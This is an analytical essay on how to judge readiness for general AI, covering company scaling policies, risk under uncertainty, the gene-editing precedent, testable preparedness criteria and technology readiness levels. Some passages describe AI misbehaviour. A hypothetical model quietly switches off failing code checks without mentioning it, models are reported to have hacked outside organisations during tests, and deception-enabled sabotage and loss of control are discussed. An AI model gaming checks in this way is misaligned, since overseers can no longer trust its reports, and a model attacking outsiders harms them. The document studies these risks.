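# Judging whether a field is ready for general AI when its consequences are poorly understood

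## What it means to call a field ready for general AI

General AI, usually called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most cognitive tasks, such as writing software, reading a contract or planning an experiment. Several companies are trying to build it. Governments, investors and researchers have to decide what to permit, fund and prepare for before anyone understands well how such systems would affect jobs, security or politics. People often ask whether the field is ready, meaning whether the companies that build the systems, the researchers who work on making them safe, and the institutions that oversee both are in a fit state to go on.

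Miles Brundage, who spent six years at OpenAI and was finally its senior advisor for AGI readiness, gave one of the plainest assessments of readiness for general AI when he left in October 2024. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" (a frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable models). He added that the world was not ready either, and he doubted that OpenAI's leaders would find any of this controversial. The Obsolete Newsletter reported that OpenAI broke up his team at the same time.

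Brundage used "ready for AGI" to mean "readiness to safely, securely, and beneficially develop, deploy, and govern increasingly capable AI systems". He also distinguished being ready now from being on track to be ready when it matters, which readers of the headline tended to miss. If AGI is four years away and a company's preparations will take three, the company is not ready today but is on track. If the preparations turn out to take six years, or AGI arrives in two, the same company will not be ready in time, even though its present state is no different.

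So "on track" takes two estimates, and both are poor. The pace of preparation depends, on Brundage's account, on safety culture inside the companies, on what regulation does to their incentives, and on how hard the safety problems turn out to be. As for the arrival date, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, found credible forecasters who expected AGI within one to four years, while the median answer in a large 2023 survey of AI researchers was 2047. (Language models drafted most of the RAND text; the human team checked its facts and citations.)

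Two years after Brundage left, the warnings came from people still in their jobs. On 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a post that "superintelligence is arriving" and that the choices of the next year would shape what followed, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). Superintelligence is a step past AGI and means AI that surpasses people in every way, though Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* notes that it has no agreed technical threshold. Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI systems that improve themselves without limits, and he asked the industry to leave its "default path".

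Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with the thrust of Wang's warning. But he objected that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or stop, or that governments should make it do so, according to Common Dreams. The objection is logical as well as political, because a person can believe the whole warning and still not know which action it counts against.

### Which step, and against what

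A field is ready for general AI when it is in a fit state to take a particular step, given the consequences that step may have. The step might be training a model, using it inside the company, or releasing it. The claim that a field is ready is neither true nor false until someone names the step and its possible consequences. Similarly, whether a fishing boat is ready depends on the voyage and the weather, since a boat that is ready for a day on the bay may not be ready for the Atlantic.

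In practice, developers can judge readiness separately for each step. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, proposed in November 2026 that developers assess risks before each new training run, before internal use and before commercial release, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Each step exposes different people. A training run creates something worth stealing. Internal use lets the model work on the company's own systems, perhaps on its own successor, and release gives people outside the company access to it. Anthropic had just put off one training run by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, which amounts to judging that step alone "not ready".

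Claims about readiness also need to name specific consequences. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs a safety start-up, said publicly in the same week as Wang's post that "we're extremely unprepared". He named AI-enabled cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, bioterrorism, and loss of control to powerful rogue AI. He may be wrong about any of these, but a hospital or a water company could check whether it is prepared for the first.

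A hypothetical company has a model that programs as well as its skilled engineers. The company is ready to let it help customers with spreadsheet formulas, because the plausible harm is a wrong number that somebody later notices. To let it hunt for flaws in other people's software, the company would need to know who is asking and what they will do with the answers, and perhaps it does not. To let it rewrite its successor's training code overnight, with nobody reading the changes until morning, the company would need grounds for trusting the model's aims as well as its skill. These are separate verdicts about the same model at the same time, and a single answer to whether the company is "ready for AGI" would blend them without showing how much each one counted.

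Whether a field counts as ready also depends on how general AI is defined. OpenAI defines it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions in use. Some measure the system against a typical worker, and others against the best professionals in nearly every cognitive task. Some require the system to choose and pursue goals without being told how. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effects, as AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

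A system might do most office work well but need a person to hand it each task. Under a purely economic definition, that system is AGI, and a government that planned to start preparing when AGI arrived would already be late. Under a definition that requires autonomy, the same government would still have time. Under the definition based on effects, nobody could say yet whether the system is AGI, which makes that definition useless as a warning, since the change has to happen before the term applies. In policy exercises in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had. Brundage disliked the term because it suggests that a system either is AGI or isn't, and his team had been working on a scale of levels instead. Another reason not to rely on the term is that a system that meets none of the eight definitions could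 still be dangerous in cybersecurity or biology.

### What gets rated

Assessments of the field rate three things. Technical maturity is how far developers have taken the technology from first principles to proven use. Safety research progress is how far researchers have come in making AI systems reliable, well-intentioned and correctable. Institutional preparedness is the ability of companies, governments and other bodies to prevent, notice and handle harm. Brundage divided institutional preparedness into OpenAI's readiness to look after powerful systems and the world's readiness to manage them, which includes regulating OpenAI.

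Adding up the three ratings can mislead, because higher technical maturity doesn't always make a field more ready. A more mature system makes fewer stupid mistakes, but it can also do more damage, so it requires better safety research and stronger institutions. If those stand still while the technology improves, the field may become less ready.

### Capability, deployment, social change

Sarma and colleagues separate three events that forecasters often treat as one. A capability arrives when some system first has it, probably inside the company that made the system. Deployment comes when people build that capability into widely used products and ways of working. Social transformation begins when it has large-scale effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states. A computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect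 on jobs until 2045 can both be right, because they are predicting different events.

Productivity gains across American factories trailed the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades. The 2023 survey of researchers shows a similar gap, with a median date of 2047 for machines that outdo people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that gap comes from the wording of the questions, to which such surveys are very sensitive. But software can spread much faster than electricity did. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and Sarma and colleagues suggest that a capable enough AI might speed up its own deployment.

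Different preparations have different deadlines. A ministry planning retraining schemes can watch the labour market and adjust as effects appear. Defences against a model that is good at breaking into computers have to be ready by the time the capability exists, when perhaps only a few dozen people know about it. The slow spread of AI through offices suggests that there is time to plan retraining, but not that there is time to prepare these defences.

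### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

"The consequences are poorly understood" covers several conditions, and they call for different responses. The economist Frank Knight separated the first two in 1921.

With risk, people know the possible outcomes and have good grounds for estimating the odds, so judging readiness is mostly a matter of calculation. A bank that uses software to read handwritten cheques, and has tested it on a million past ones, knows roughly how many it will misread next month and can set money aside for the errors.

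Under uncertainty, people can name the outcome but cannot agree on its odds. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave 30 percent. The experts disagreed even though the event was clearly defined, and more calculation will not resolve their disagreement.

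Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how developers build it and how societies govern it, and so is not fixed. If he is right, which seems hard to deny, a single probability of catastrophe is a poor guide to readiness. A decision-maker needs to know how much that probability would change if she waited, tested more, or went ahead.

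Ignorance is worse, because nobody has even thought of the outcome as a possibility. Around 1930, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants that were neither flammable nor toxic, unlike the ones then in use. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland did not work out until 1974 that these gases would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. A careful review in 1930 would have approved them and been right about every hazard the reviewers had thought to examine.

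Policy analysts speak of deep uncertainty when people can agree neither on the possible outcomes nor on their probabilities. With general AI, error rates on familiar tasks are a matter of risk, and the chance of losing control of a system is a matter of uncertainty. General AI also involves ignorance, meaning consequences that nobody can yet name, as damage to the ozone layer was when CFCs came into use.

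Waiting to learn a technology's effects has its own problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma after David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people could easily change it, but they cannot foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are visible, industry and daily life depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In 1930, replacing CFC refrigerants would have hurt only a few factories. By 1974, refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans depended on CFCs, and governments did not sign a treaty limiting them until 1987.

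Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, sees AI in much this light. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. He does not claim the figure is precise, and uses it to represent several basic disputes that he does not expect anyone to settle until it is too late to change course. The dilemma may be more severe in some cases than in others, though. A company can shut down a model on its own servers within hours, but it cannot recall a model whose files it has published or reverse the effects on a profession that has stopped training juniors.

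### Three positions

Some people conclude that nobody can judge readiness for unknown consequences. Calling a field ready means claiming that its protections are good enough for any serious harm that may come, and no test covers a harm that nobody has conceived. More rigorous laboratory testing does not help, because many of the effects on society only exist once society is using general AI. Irving's essay supplies much of the material for this view, but he also thinks that people must act without the answers and should pause development now.

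The argument proves too much, because it would have applied equally to the telephone. Some preparation also works without a list of hazards. Inspectors who hear of accidents quickly, companies that can shut their systems down and a state that can support people who lose their income will all be useful in emergencies nobody predicted. Sarma and colleagues recommend this sort of planning, and point out that defence planners prepare for serious contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are. Assessors can rate these abilities, but they can't be sure from the rating that the abilities will be enough.

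Others hold that people can judge readiness piece by piece, through use. Developers would release a modest system, watch what goes wrong, fix it, and then release a stronger one. Those who see AI as a normal technology that will spread at the pace of institutions tend to think this way, and the electrification figures support their view. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed a more cautious version, in which developers must show adequate safeguards before they pass each capability threshold.

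This helps by turning the Collingridge dilemma into a series of smaller ones. But it works only if the failures at each step are visible and small enough to survive, people have time to learn from them before the next step, and the next system resembles the last closely enough for the lessons to carry over. Wang fears that progress will outrun what people can understand or monitor. OpenAI partly agrees, conceding in the same proposal that even a perfectly aligned system, one that pursues what its developers intend, might slip beyond human control if it were far enough beyond human understanding. Safe releases of weaker models provide little evidence about whether people could control such a system.

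Another view is that one can establish that a field is unready but never that it is ready. A single missing safeguard, if the step really needs it, is enough reason not to go ahead, and one can find it without knowing all the consequences. Existing safeguards can't establish readiness, however many there are, because the list of dangers may be incomplete. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, reasons from a missing item of this kind. He denies that the field is just a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, and he infers that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

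Stated without limits, this view makes "not ready" true of every technology at every time, so the verdict is uninformative. Delay also does harm, and some of it would fall on people who are ill now if AI does for medicine what its builders hope. The verdict becomes informative when the assessor says which safeguard is missing, for which step, and what evidence would show that it is in place. Outsiders need to be able to check that evidence. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to start its postponed training run, and that nobody else can audit the decision.

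## Choosing the decision and writing the criteria in advance

An outsider can check a verdict of "ready" only if the assessor wrote down beforehand which decision she was judging and what evidence would settle it. People who look at the results first tend to choose a standard that the results meet, often without noticing.

Medicine offers some evidence of this. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large heart-disease trials of drugs and supplements funded by one American institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Around 2000, researchers began registering in advance the outcome by which they would judge a trial. Other things in medicine also changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

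### One set of results, four decisions

Besides deciding whether to train a model, use it inside the company and release it, a developer must decide whether to let it do AI research, perhaps on its own successor. Anthropic now makes these four decisions separately. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that by the end of November 2026 the company had put off its next training run, delayed the full internal use of a frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. It had also set a 14-day wait before any new advanced model could help to build its successors.

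Suppose a company finds two problems with a new model. In 1 of every 2,000 programming tasks, the model switches off a check its code was failing and doesn't mention it. In 1 of every 500 attempts, a skilled attacker gets past the safeguards and obtains instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen.

These results might be good enough for supervised use inside the company. If engineers give the model 200 tasks a day and read every change, it will disable a check about once every ten days, and they have a fair chance of catching it. The staff are vetted and have little reason to ask about pathogens. The second finding rules out public release, since anyone who wants the instructions can make 500 attempts in an afternoon. The first finding rules out unsupervised research, where the model would do 20,000 tasks a night with nobody reading the changes. It would disable about ten checks each night,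 some of them perhaps in the code that will test its successor.

The decision to continue training depends largely on whether someone could steal a copy of the model, and neither finding is evidence about that. The criteria should therefore state what happens when the evidence for a decision is missing, because otherwise people will treat the absence of bad results as a pass.

### Listing what could follow

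Each decision needs a list of its possible consequences, and the easiest to list are those that have already happened somewhere. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports several from 2026. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its model Claude had hacked three organisations, and Google disclosed that its model Gemini had broken into three companies during a test of its hacking skills. Any developer who runs such a test now has to include an attack on outsiders among the known consequences.

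Suspected consequences, such as an amateur making a pathogen with a model's help, have a plausible mechanism but no confirmed case. For these, the assessor should write out each step of the mechanism, because a safeguard has to block one of them.

Two teams can roughly estimate how many consequences nobody has listed by working separately and comparing their lists. Say the first team names 20 hazards and the second names 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it found about half of all hazards, there are around 30 in total. Together the teams have named 25, so about 5 are missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, from the share of marked fish in a second catch. The estimate is too low when the teams think alike, as two teams from one company probably will, and it leaves out anything nobody could have conceived of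 at the time.

The only way to allow for unlisted consequences is to put conditions on the step itself. A company might release a model to a thousand users for a month before offering it to everyone, and keep the power to withdraw it. It might also pay someone to look for effects that were on neither list.

People who work on AI safety often make lists that are too narrow. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider what would follow if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade. They list ten "grand challenges", and loss of control to misaligned AI is one of them. The others are

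- highly destructive technologies, such as new bioweapons and swarms of insect-sized drones;
- concentration of power in a few hands;
- ways for a regime to fix its values in place for good;
- the legal and moral standing of AI systems;
- claims on resources in space;
- competition that rewards the reckless;
- damage to people's ability to reason together;
- the risk of wasting or hoarding the new abundance;
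- unknown unknowns.

A list confined to alignment would cover one heading in ten. That count shouldn't carry much weight, since the headings differ in importance and someone could divide them differently. Solving alignment might even make one of the other problems worse. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and officials, who could refuse orders. An automated army that did exactly what its commander intended would be well aligned, at least with him, and would remove that check.

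Nobody can require answers to all ten problems before approving a chatbot. MacAskill and Moorhouse sort the problems by timing. They think preparation should start now for those that will arrive before AI can help solve them, or where the chance to act will end early. Setting rules on who may control an automated army belongs in that group, because people will agree to limits more readily before they know who would gain from breaking them. Most work on nanotechnology can wait. A reader who doubts the forecast of a century's progress in a decade will drop some of the problems, perhaps starting with space, but damage to public reasoning doesn't depend on that forecast.

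### Safe, and with public support

A criterion also needs a judge, a test and a burden of proof, meaning a rule about which side loses if the evidence is unclear.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once most scientists agree that developers will do the work "safely and controllably" and there is strong public support, according to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from both left and right.

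The statement puts the burden of proof on those who want to build, since the ban would stay until both conditions hold. But it doesn't specify who would decide whether they hold, or by what test. Nobody has said which scientists count towards the consensus or how many may dissent. The second condition, public support, is just as undefined. A reader's comment under plex (2025), in *Statement on Superintelligence*, cites polling in which 64 percent wanted superhuman AI held back pending proof and 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. If those figures are right, the public has not given its support, though it is unclear what percentage would be enough. The vagueness probably helped to gather signatures from people who agree on little else.

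Scientists have already set a similar pair of conditions for another technology, the editing of human embryos. Changes to an embryo's genes are called germline edits because the child can pass them on to descendants. In early 2015 a team in Guangzhou reported the first attempt to edit human embryos, using ones that could not develop into babies. That December the science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington. Its organising committee declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. The committee said no proposed use met these conditions, and asked for regular reviews.

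The second condition soon began to weaken. In 2017 a report from the American academies concluded that clinical trials might be permissible for serious diseases under strict rules. It recommended ongoing public participation, which is much easier to demonstrate than consensus.

In November 2018, just before the second summit, in Hong Kong, news broke that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, had edited the embryos of twin girls who had already been born. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV by disabling a gene called CCR5. The girls had little need of this because, although their father was HIV-positive, doctors can already prevent infection in such cases by washing the sperm. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that He was imitating, and nobody knew their long-term effects. That week, He and his colleagues published five ethical principles of their own, which included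 no test of public agreement.

The summit's organisers called the work irresponsible and said it broke international norms. In the same statement, they called for a responsible route towards clinical trials. A third child was born in 2019. That December, a Shenzhen court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and found that his team had forged ethics papers.

In 2020 an international commission of the American academies and the Royal Society made the safety condition much more precise. It said that nobody should attempt a pregnancy until researchers could reliably make exact changes in human embryos without unwanted ones, and that the first uses should be limited to serious single-gene diseases in couples with few or no other options. It asked each country to meet the public condition by holding an extensive debate before deciding. The organisers of the third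 summit, in London in March 2023, concluded that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time" because the safety standards had not been met and there were no rules or ethical principles for responsible use.

So the conditions remained policy for more than seven years, through three summits and the scandal over He's work. Because scientists had written them down in 2015, before that work, their colleagues could use them to condemn it within days. The conditions could not stop a researcher who worked in secret and decided for himself whether he had met them. Several scientists abroad had known or suspected what he was doing but had no obvious place to report it. The 2020 commission proposed an international body to receive such reports.

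We should not expect the same restraint in AI. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can screen their embryos instead of editing them, so few people lost much by waiting. AI companies stand to lose a great deal by waiting, and the first to break a norm might gain a lead over its rivals. However, a large training run would be harder to hide than He Jiankui's work on a few embryos.

### Thresholds in company policies

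AI companies have written criteria based on what a model can do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first adopted in September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. If a model passed a threshold, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards. If it couldn't do so in time, it would pause development and deployment, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains.

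The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in February and has four thresholds. The first covers models that can help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, and the second covers models that can help expert teams make far worse ones. The third applies when a model has enough access and ability to deceive that it could sabotage the company's work, and the fourth when AI can automate research or greatly speed it up. Anthropic thinks a developer that reaches any of these thresholds should make a "strong argument" that catastrophe will not follow. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is also an employee, decide whether the company's own risk assessment is adequate. In some cases an outside reviewer must publish an opinion but cannot veto the decision.

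Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing a High model and while still developing a Critical one. An internal group advises, the company's leaders decide, and the board can overrule them. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

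Both companies accept the burden of proof in principle and then decide for themselves whether they have met it. The burden matters most when the tests are inconclusive, which they often are. Anthropic (2026) reported, when announcing the new policy, that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests it can run. It can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials with human volunteers might settle the question, but they take so long that stronger models are released before the results come in. Anthropic treated the models in question as dangerous and applied the stricter safeguards. A company that required proof of danger before acting could have left its safeguards unchanged after seeing the same results.

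The author of a numerical threshold also has to specify how to measure it, to avoid disputes about whether it has been reached. Anthropic set its research threshold at the point where AI could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) had to clarify that it meant progress in what AI systems can do, because readers could have taken it to mean the productivity of researchers. That November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the company's internal data and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, largely thanks to AI itself, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The estimate resembles the threshold but doesn't establish that Anthropic had reached it, because METR used a different baseline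 year and only one class of tasks, and AI was not the whole cause.

### The retreat from the pause pledge

The February revision removed the promise to pause. Anthropic gave several reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act on them. Governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness. No single company could put some of the safeguards for later models in place alone. For instance, meeting the strictest standard for protecting a model from theft is "currently not possible", according to a RAND report that Anthropic cites. And if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of development.

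Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead in highly capable models. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make a strong case for their safety, and it cannot yet match them. Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless competitor.

The blogger thezvi replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises many people had relied on for important decisions. He called the new document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time and outsiders have to trust the company. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity on the day of the release, had expected some people to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned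 it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have thought the policy was more binding.

The employee seems right about the text, and thezvi seems right about its value. If a company can withdraw a pledge just when it becomes hard to keep, outsiders can't base plans on it. Anthropic's reasons for giving up the pause also differ in strength. Ambiguous tests are a reason to write better ones or to count an unclear result as a fail, but they don't by themselves justify giving up the pause. The argument from competition does justify it, if a pause by one company would leave the world less safe.

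According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped commitments to pause at danger thresholds, and accused the companies of "moving the goalposts". The institute is a campaign group and several of the reviewers share its worries, but readers can easily check the changes in the published policies.

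Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic delayed a training run by six weeks. Its shares rose almost 16 percent that day, so investors apparently didn't think the delay would be ruinous, but that is little evidence of how they would react to a year's delay. Amodei proposed that the law block the training or deployment of models past certain thresholds unless safety has kept up. This resembles the pledge Anthropic dropped, except that it would bind competitors too. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next, while Anthropic is trying 14.

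Anthropic has written at least one criterion that it could plainly have failed. In February 2026 it set itself the goal of finding ways around its own chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the deadline as 1 January 2027 and the method as a report comparing the two sets of findings. In October Anthropic announced that it had succeeded. But it judged its own result, and it compared itself with bounty hunters, although part of its aim was to keep ahead of state-backed attackers.

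### Turning "society is prepared" into a test

At a summit in India in February 2026, Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Canadian think tank CIGI said that AGI and superintelligence were among the scenarios "we're least ready for" (Republic World, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). He is probably right, but it is hard to say what finding would prove him wrong. It would be just as hard to disprove a claim that society was prepared.

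To make the minister's claim testable, begin with the decision. Say it is the general release, in one country, of a model that finds and exploits software flaws as well as a skilled professional. One suspected consequence is that criminals will use it to lock hospitals out of their own computers. What matters then is whether hospitals can recover, and the criterion might read as follows:

*Before 1 June, the national cybersecurity agency will pick 20 hospitals at random and, without warning, ask each to restore its patient records from backups within 24 hours, on a separate copy of its systems. If fewer than 18 succeed, or if the exercise has not taken place, the country is not prepared for this release. The agency will publish the result.*

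The choice of 18 is debatable, but we can calculate how often a country would pass. If only 70 percent of the country's hospitals could do this, 18 or more of the 20 would succeed about 3.5 percent of the time, so an unprepared country would rarely pass by luck. If 95 percent could, the country would pass about 92 percent of the time. A minister who finds a 3.5 percent chance of a false pass too high can ask for a larger sample.

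Passing would show that hospitals can recover their records, but it would show little about water companies or people who lose their jobs, so each of those needs its own criterion. The criterion for unemployment might be whether the benefits office can still pay new claimants within three weeks when claims rise fivefold. The allowance for unlisted consequences can also have a criterion. The agency could telephone the developer at a time of its choosing and measure how long the company takes to shut off all access to the model.

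Somebody will want to change the numbers later, and may have good reason to. For example, 24 hours could turn out to be far too long for an intensive care unit. The agency can allow changes by announcing them before the next exercise and publishing the results under both the old and new rules side by side.

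## Rating the maturity of the technology

Engineers rate the maturity of a technology on a scale of technology readiness levels. A NASA researcher drew up seven levels in 1974, and the agency formally defined them in 1989 and later extended them to nine. The US Department of Defense, the European Union's research programmes and much of industry now use the scale. A level records how developed a technology is and, above all, where it has worked: on paper, in a laboratory, in a setting that imitates the real one, or in real use.

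The table below follows the *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The right-hand column applies each level to a hypothetical sensor that finds gas leaks along pipelines.

| Level | What the developers have done | The leak sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observed and reported a basic principle | Chemists publish a paper on a coating that conducts electricity better when methane touches it |
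| 2 | Worked out an application | An engineer proposes a leak sensor and calculates how it would behave |
| 3 | Proved the critical function in the laboratory | A coated strip reacts to methane about as strongly as she calculated |
| 4 | Made the components work together in the laboratory | The strip, a battery and a transmitter, wired up on a bench, report a leak |
| 5 | Made the components work in a relevant environment | The same assembly works in a chamber with wind, damp and frost |
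| 6 | Demonstrated a prototype in a relevant environment | A sensor close to its final size and weight works in the chamber |
| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype in the operational environment | The prototype finds leaks on a working pipeline |
| 8 | Completed the actual system and qualified it by testing | The final sensor passes its tests across the full range of weather it will meet |
| 9 | Proved the actual system in operation | Pipeline companies use the sensor, and it finds their leaks |

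A "relevant environment" is a test setting that simulates the most important and most stressful parts of the real one. The maturity rating depends heavily on who decides which parts those are.

GAO recommends leaving the rating to an independent team. The team first identifies the critical technologies, which are those the system needs and that are either new or used in a new way. A sensor's ordinary battery wouldn't count unless it had to survive unusual cold. Hardware that has worked for years becomes critical again when a programme uses it in a harsher environment.

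Next, the team and the programme's manager agree on what evidence each level requires. The team then reads the test reports, interviews the people who ran the tests and checks that the test setting was close enough to the real one. If the evidence is insufficient, the team asks for more. If the tests were unsuitable, it can decline to give a level. Members who disagree put their reasons in the report. GAO generally wants a critical technology at level 7 before anyone builds it into a product, but it accepts level 6 for spacecraft because testing in space beforehand is rarely practical.

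### Why the levels can't be averaged

The scale is ordinal, so it ranks technologies without measuring how far apart they are. The step from level 4 to level 5 may take a month or ten years.

Suppose two designs each need two new technologies. Design A has one at level 4 and one at level 8, and design B has one at level 5 and one at level 6. A averages 6 and B averages 5.5, so A looks more mature. If an engineer instead labels each level with the years it usually takes to reach it (3 for level 4, 8 for level 5, 9 for level 6 and 11 for level 8), the order of the levels is unchanged, but A averages 7 and B averages 8.5. The ranking depends on how the levels are numbered, so we can't use it to judge which design is more mature.

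The lowest level doesn't have this problem, because A's weaker technology is behind B's under either numbering. GAO therefore rates a group of technologies at the level of its least mature member. This also makes practical sense, since a superb transmitter doesn't help a sensor that can't detect methane outdoors. But the lowest level doesn't show whether one technology is behind or ten are, so a decision-maker should ask to see the whole list of ratings.

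### What the levels predict

GAO has long argued that programmes go wrong when they start with immature technology. In 1999 it compared four products. The Comanche army helicopter began development with key technologies at levels 3 to 5. Its cost rose 101 percent and its schedule slipped 120 percent. An anti-tank munition with technologies at levels 2 and 3 cost 88 percent more than planned and its schedule slipped 62 percent. A Hughes satellite with a new solar array at level 6 and a Jaguar car with adaptive cruise control and voice controls at level 8 had no overruns or delays.

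The comparison covers only four products. The two troubled ones were weapons and the other two were commercial, so it can't separate the effect of maturity from the effect of having the Pentagon as a customer. GAO itself says that changes in the Comanche's scope, funding and pace contributed to its troubles.

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) assessed a larger sample of 62 weapon programmes, with a total investment of over $950 billion. Costs grew by 32.3 percent in programmes that began development with immature technologies, and by 2.6 percent in those that began with mature ones. The difference is large, but nobody assigned the programmes to these groups at random. An ambitious weapon is more likely to need untried technology, and also more likely to overrun for other reasons. The mature group was also small, since only 16 percent of the systems had fully mature technologies at the start,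 or about ten systems if the figure covers all 62.

A programme can also run into trouble despite a high rating. Researchers who looked back at eight defence programmes found that six had declared their technologies mature and still suffered serious delays and overruns. Both findings can be true if immature technology makes trouble likely but is only one of its causes.

Organisations also go ahead despite low ratings. By 2008, the US Army's Future Combat Systems programme, a set of 14 weapon systems joined by a network, was halfway through its schedule and had spent $12 billion, but 42 of its 44 critical technologies were still immature. It was cancelled in 2011. *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (Army Times, 2026) reports that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered a Pentagon fast track between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies. Some of the technologies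 were below level 3, although the fast track is meant to produce a prototype or something usable within two to five years. GAO reported in 2026 that the immature technologies were delaying the programmes' move to the next stage.

All of this evidence concerns cost and delay, which fall mainly on the buyer. None of these comparisons measured harm to other people, and it isn't obvious that mature technologies would do less of it.

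### Levels for machine learning

The scale is hard to apply to machine learning, because a model can fail when its input differs from the data it was trained on. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee et al., 2021) revises the levels to deal with this. Its levels run from 0, where researchers are still working out the mathematics, to 9, where a company has deployed the system and continues to monitor it.

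A panel must review the work before a team can leave any level, and the panel changes as the work gets closer to users. At level 0 the head of the research group is the only reviewer. At level 1, where quick and messy code is fine, fellow researchers check the experiments. Engineers join at level 3, when the code has to become reliable enough for others to build on. At level 4 the team tries the technology on data from a real application and has to discuss what harm it might do. Lavin and colleagues think level 5 should be hard to pass, because the organisation then commits money to turning the research into a product.

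They also regard moving backwards, which they call a switchback, as a normal part of a project. For example, a team that has proved a principle at level 2 may send part of the work on towards a prototype and return the rest to basic research.

Like GAO, they rate a system at the level of its least mature part, and they count the data as a part. For example, a hospital program that spots tumours in scans may have a level 6 model, but if the software that collects scans from a second hospital is a level 3 prototype, the program is at level 3 at that hospital.

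This rule is awkward for companies that build frontier models, because they replace their models every few months and each new model counts as a new part. A new model may be better than the old one on nearly every test and still have no record of its own. If a company swaps it into a proven product, the product's maturity rating should drop until somebody has checked the product again, but in practice customers often get the new model the same day.

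More fundamentally, Lavin and colleagues' process doesn't match how general models are developed and used. It has a team choose an application, write down its requirements and gather data that represent it. The makers of a general model mostly finish the model first, and then millions of people find applications for it, including many that the makers never considered and nobody wrote requirements for.

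### Five gates

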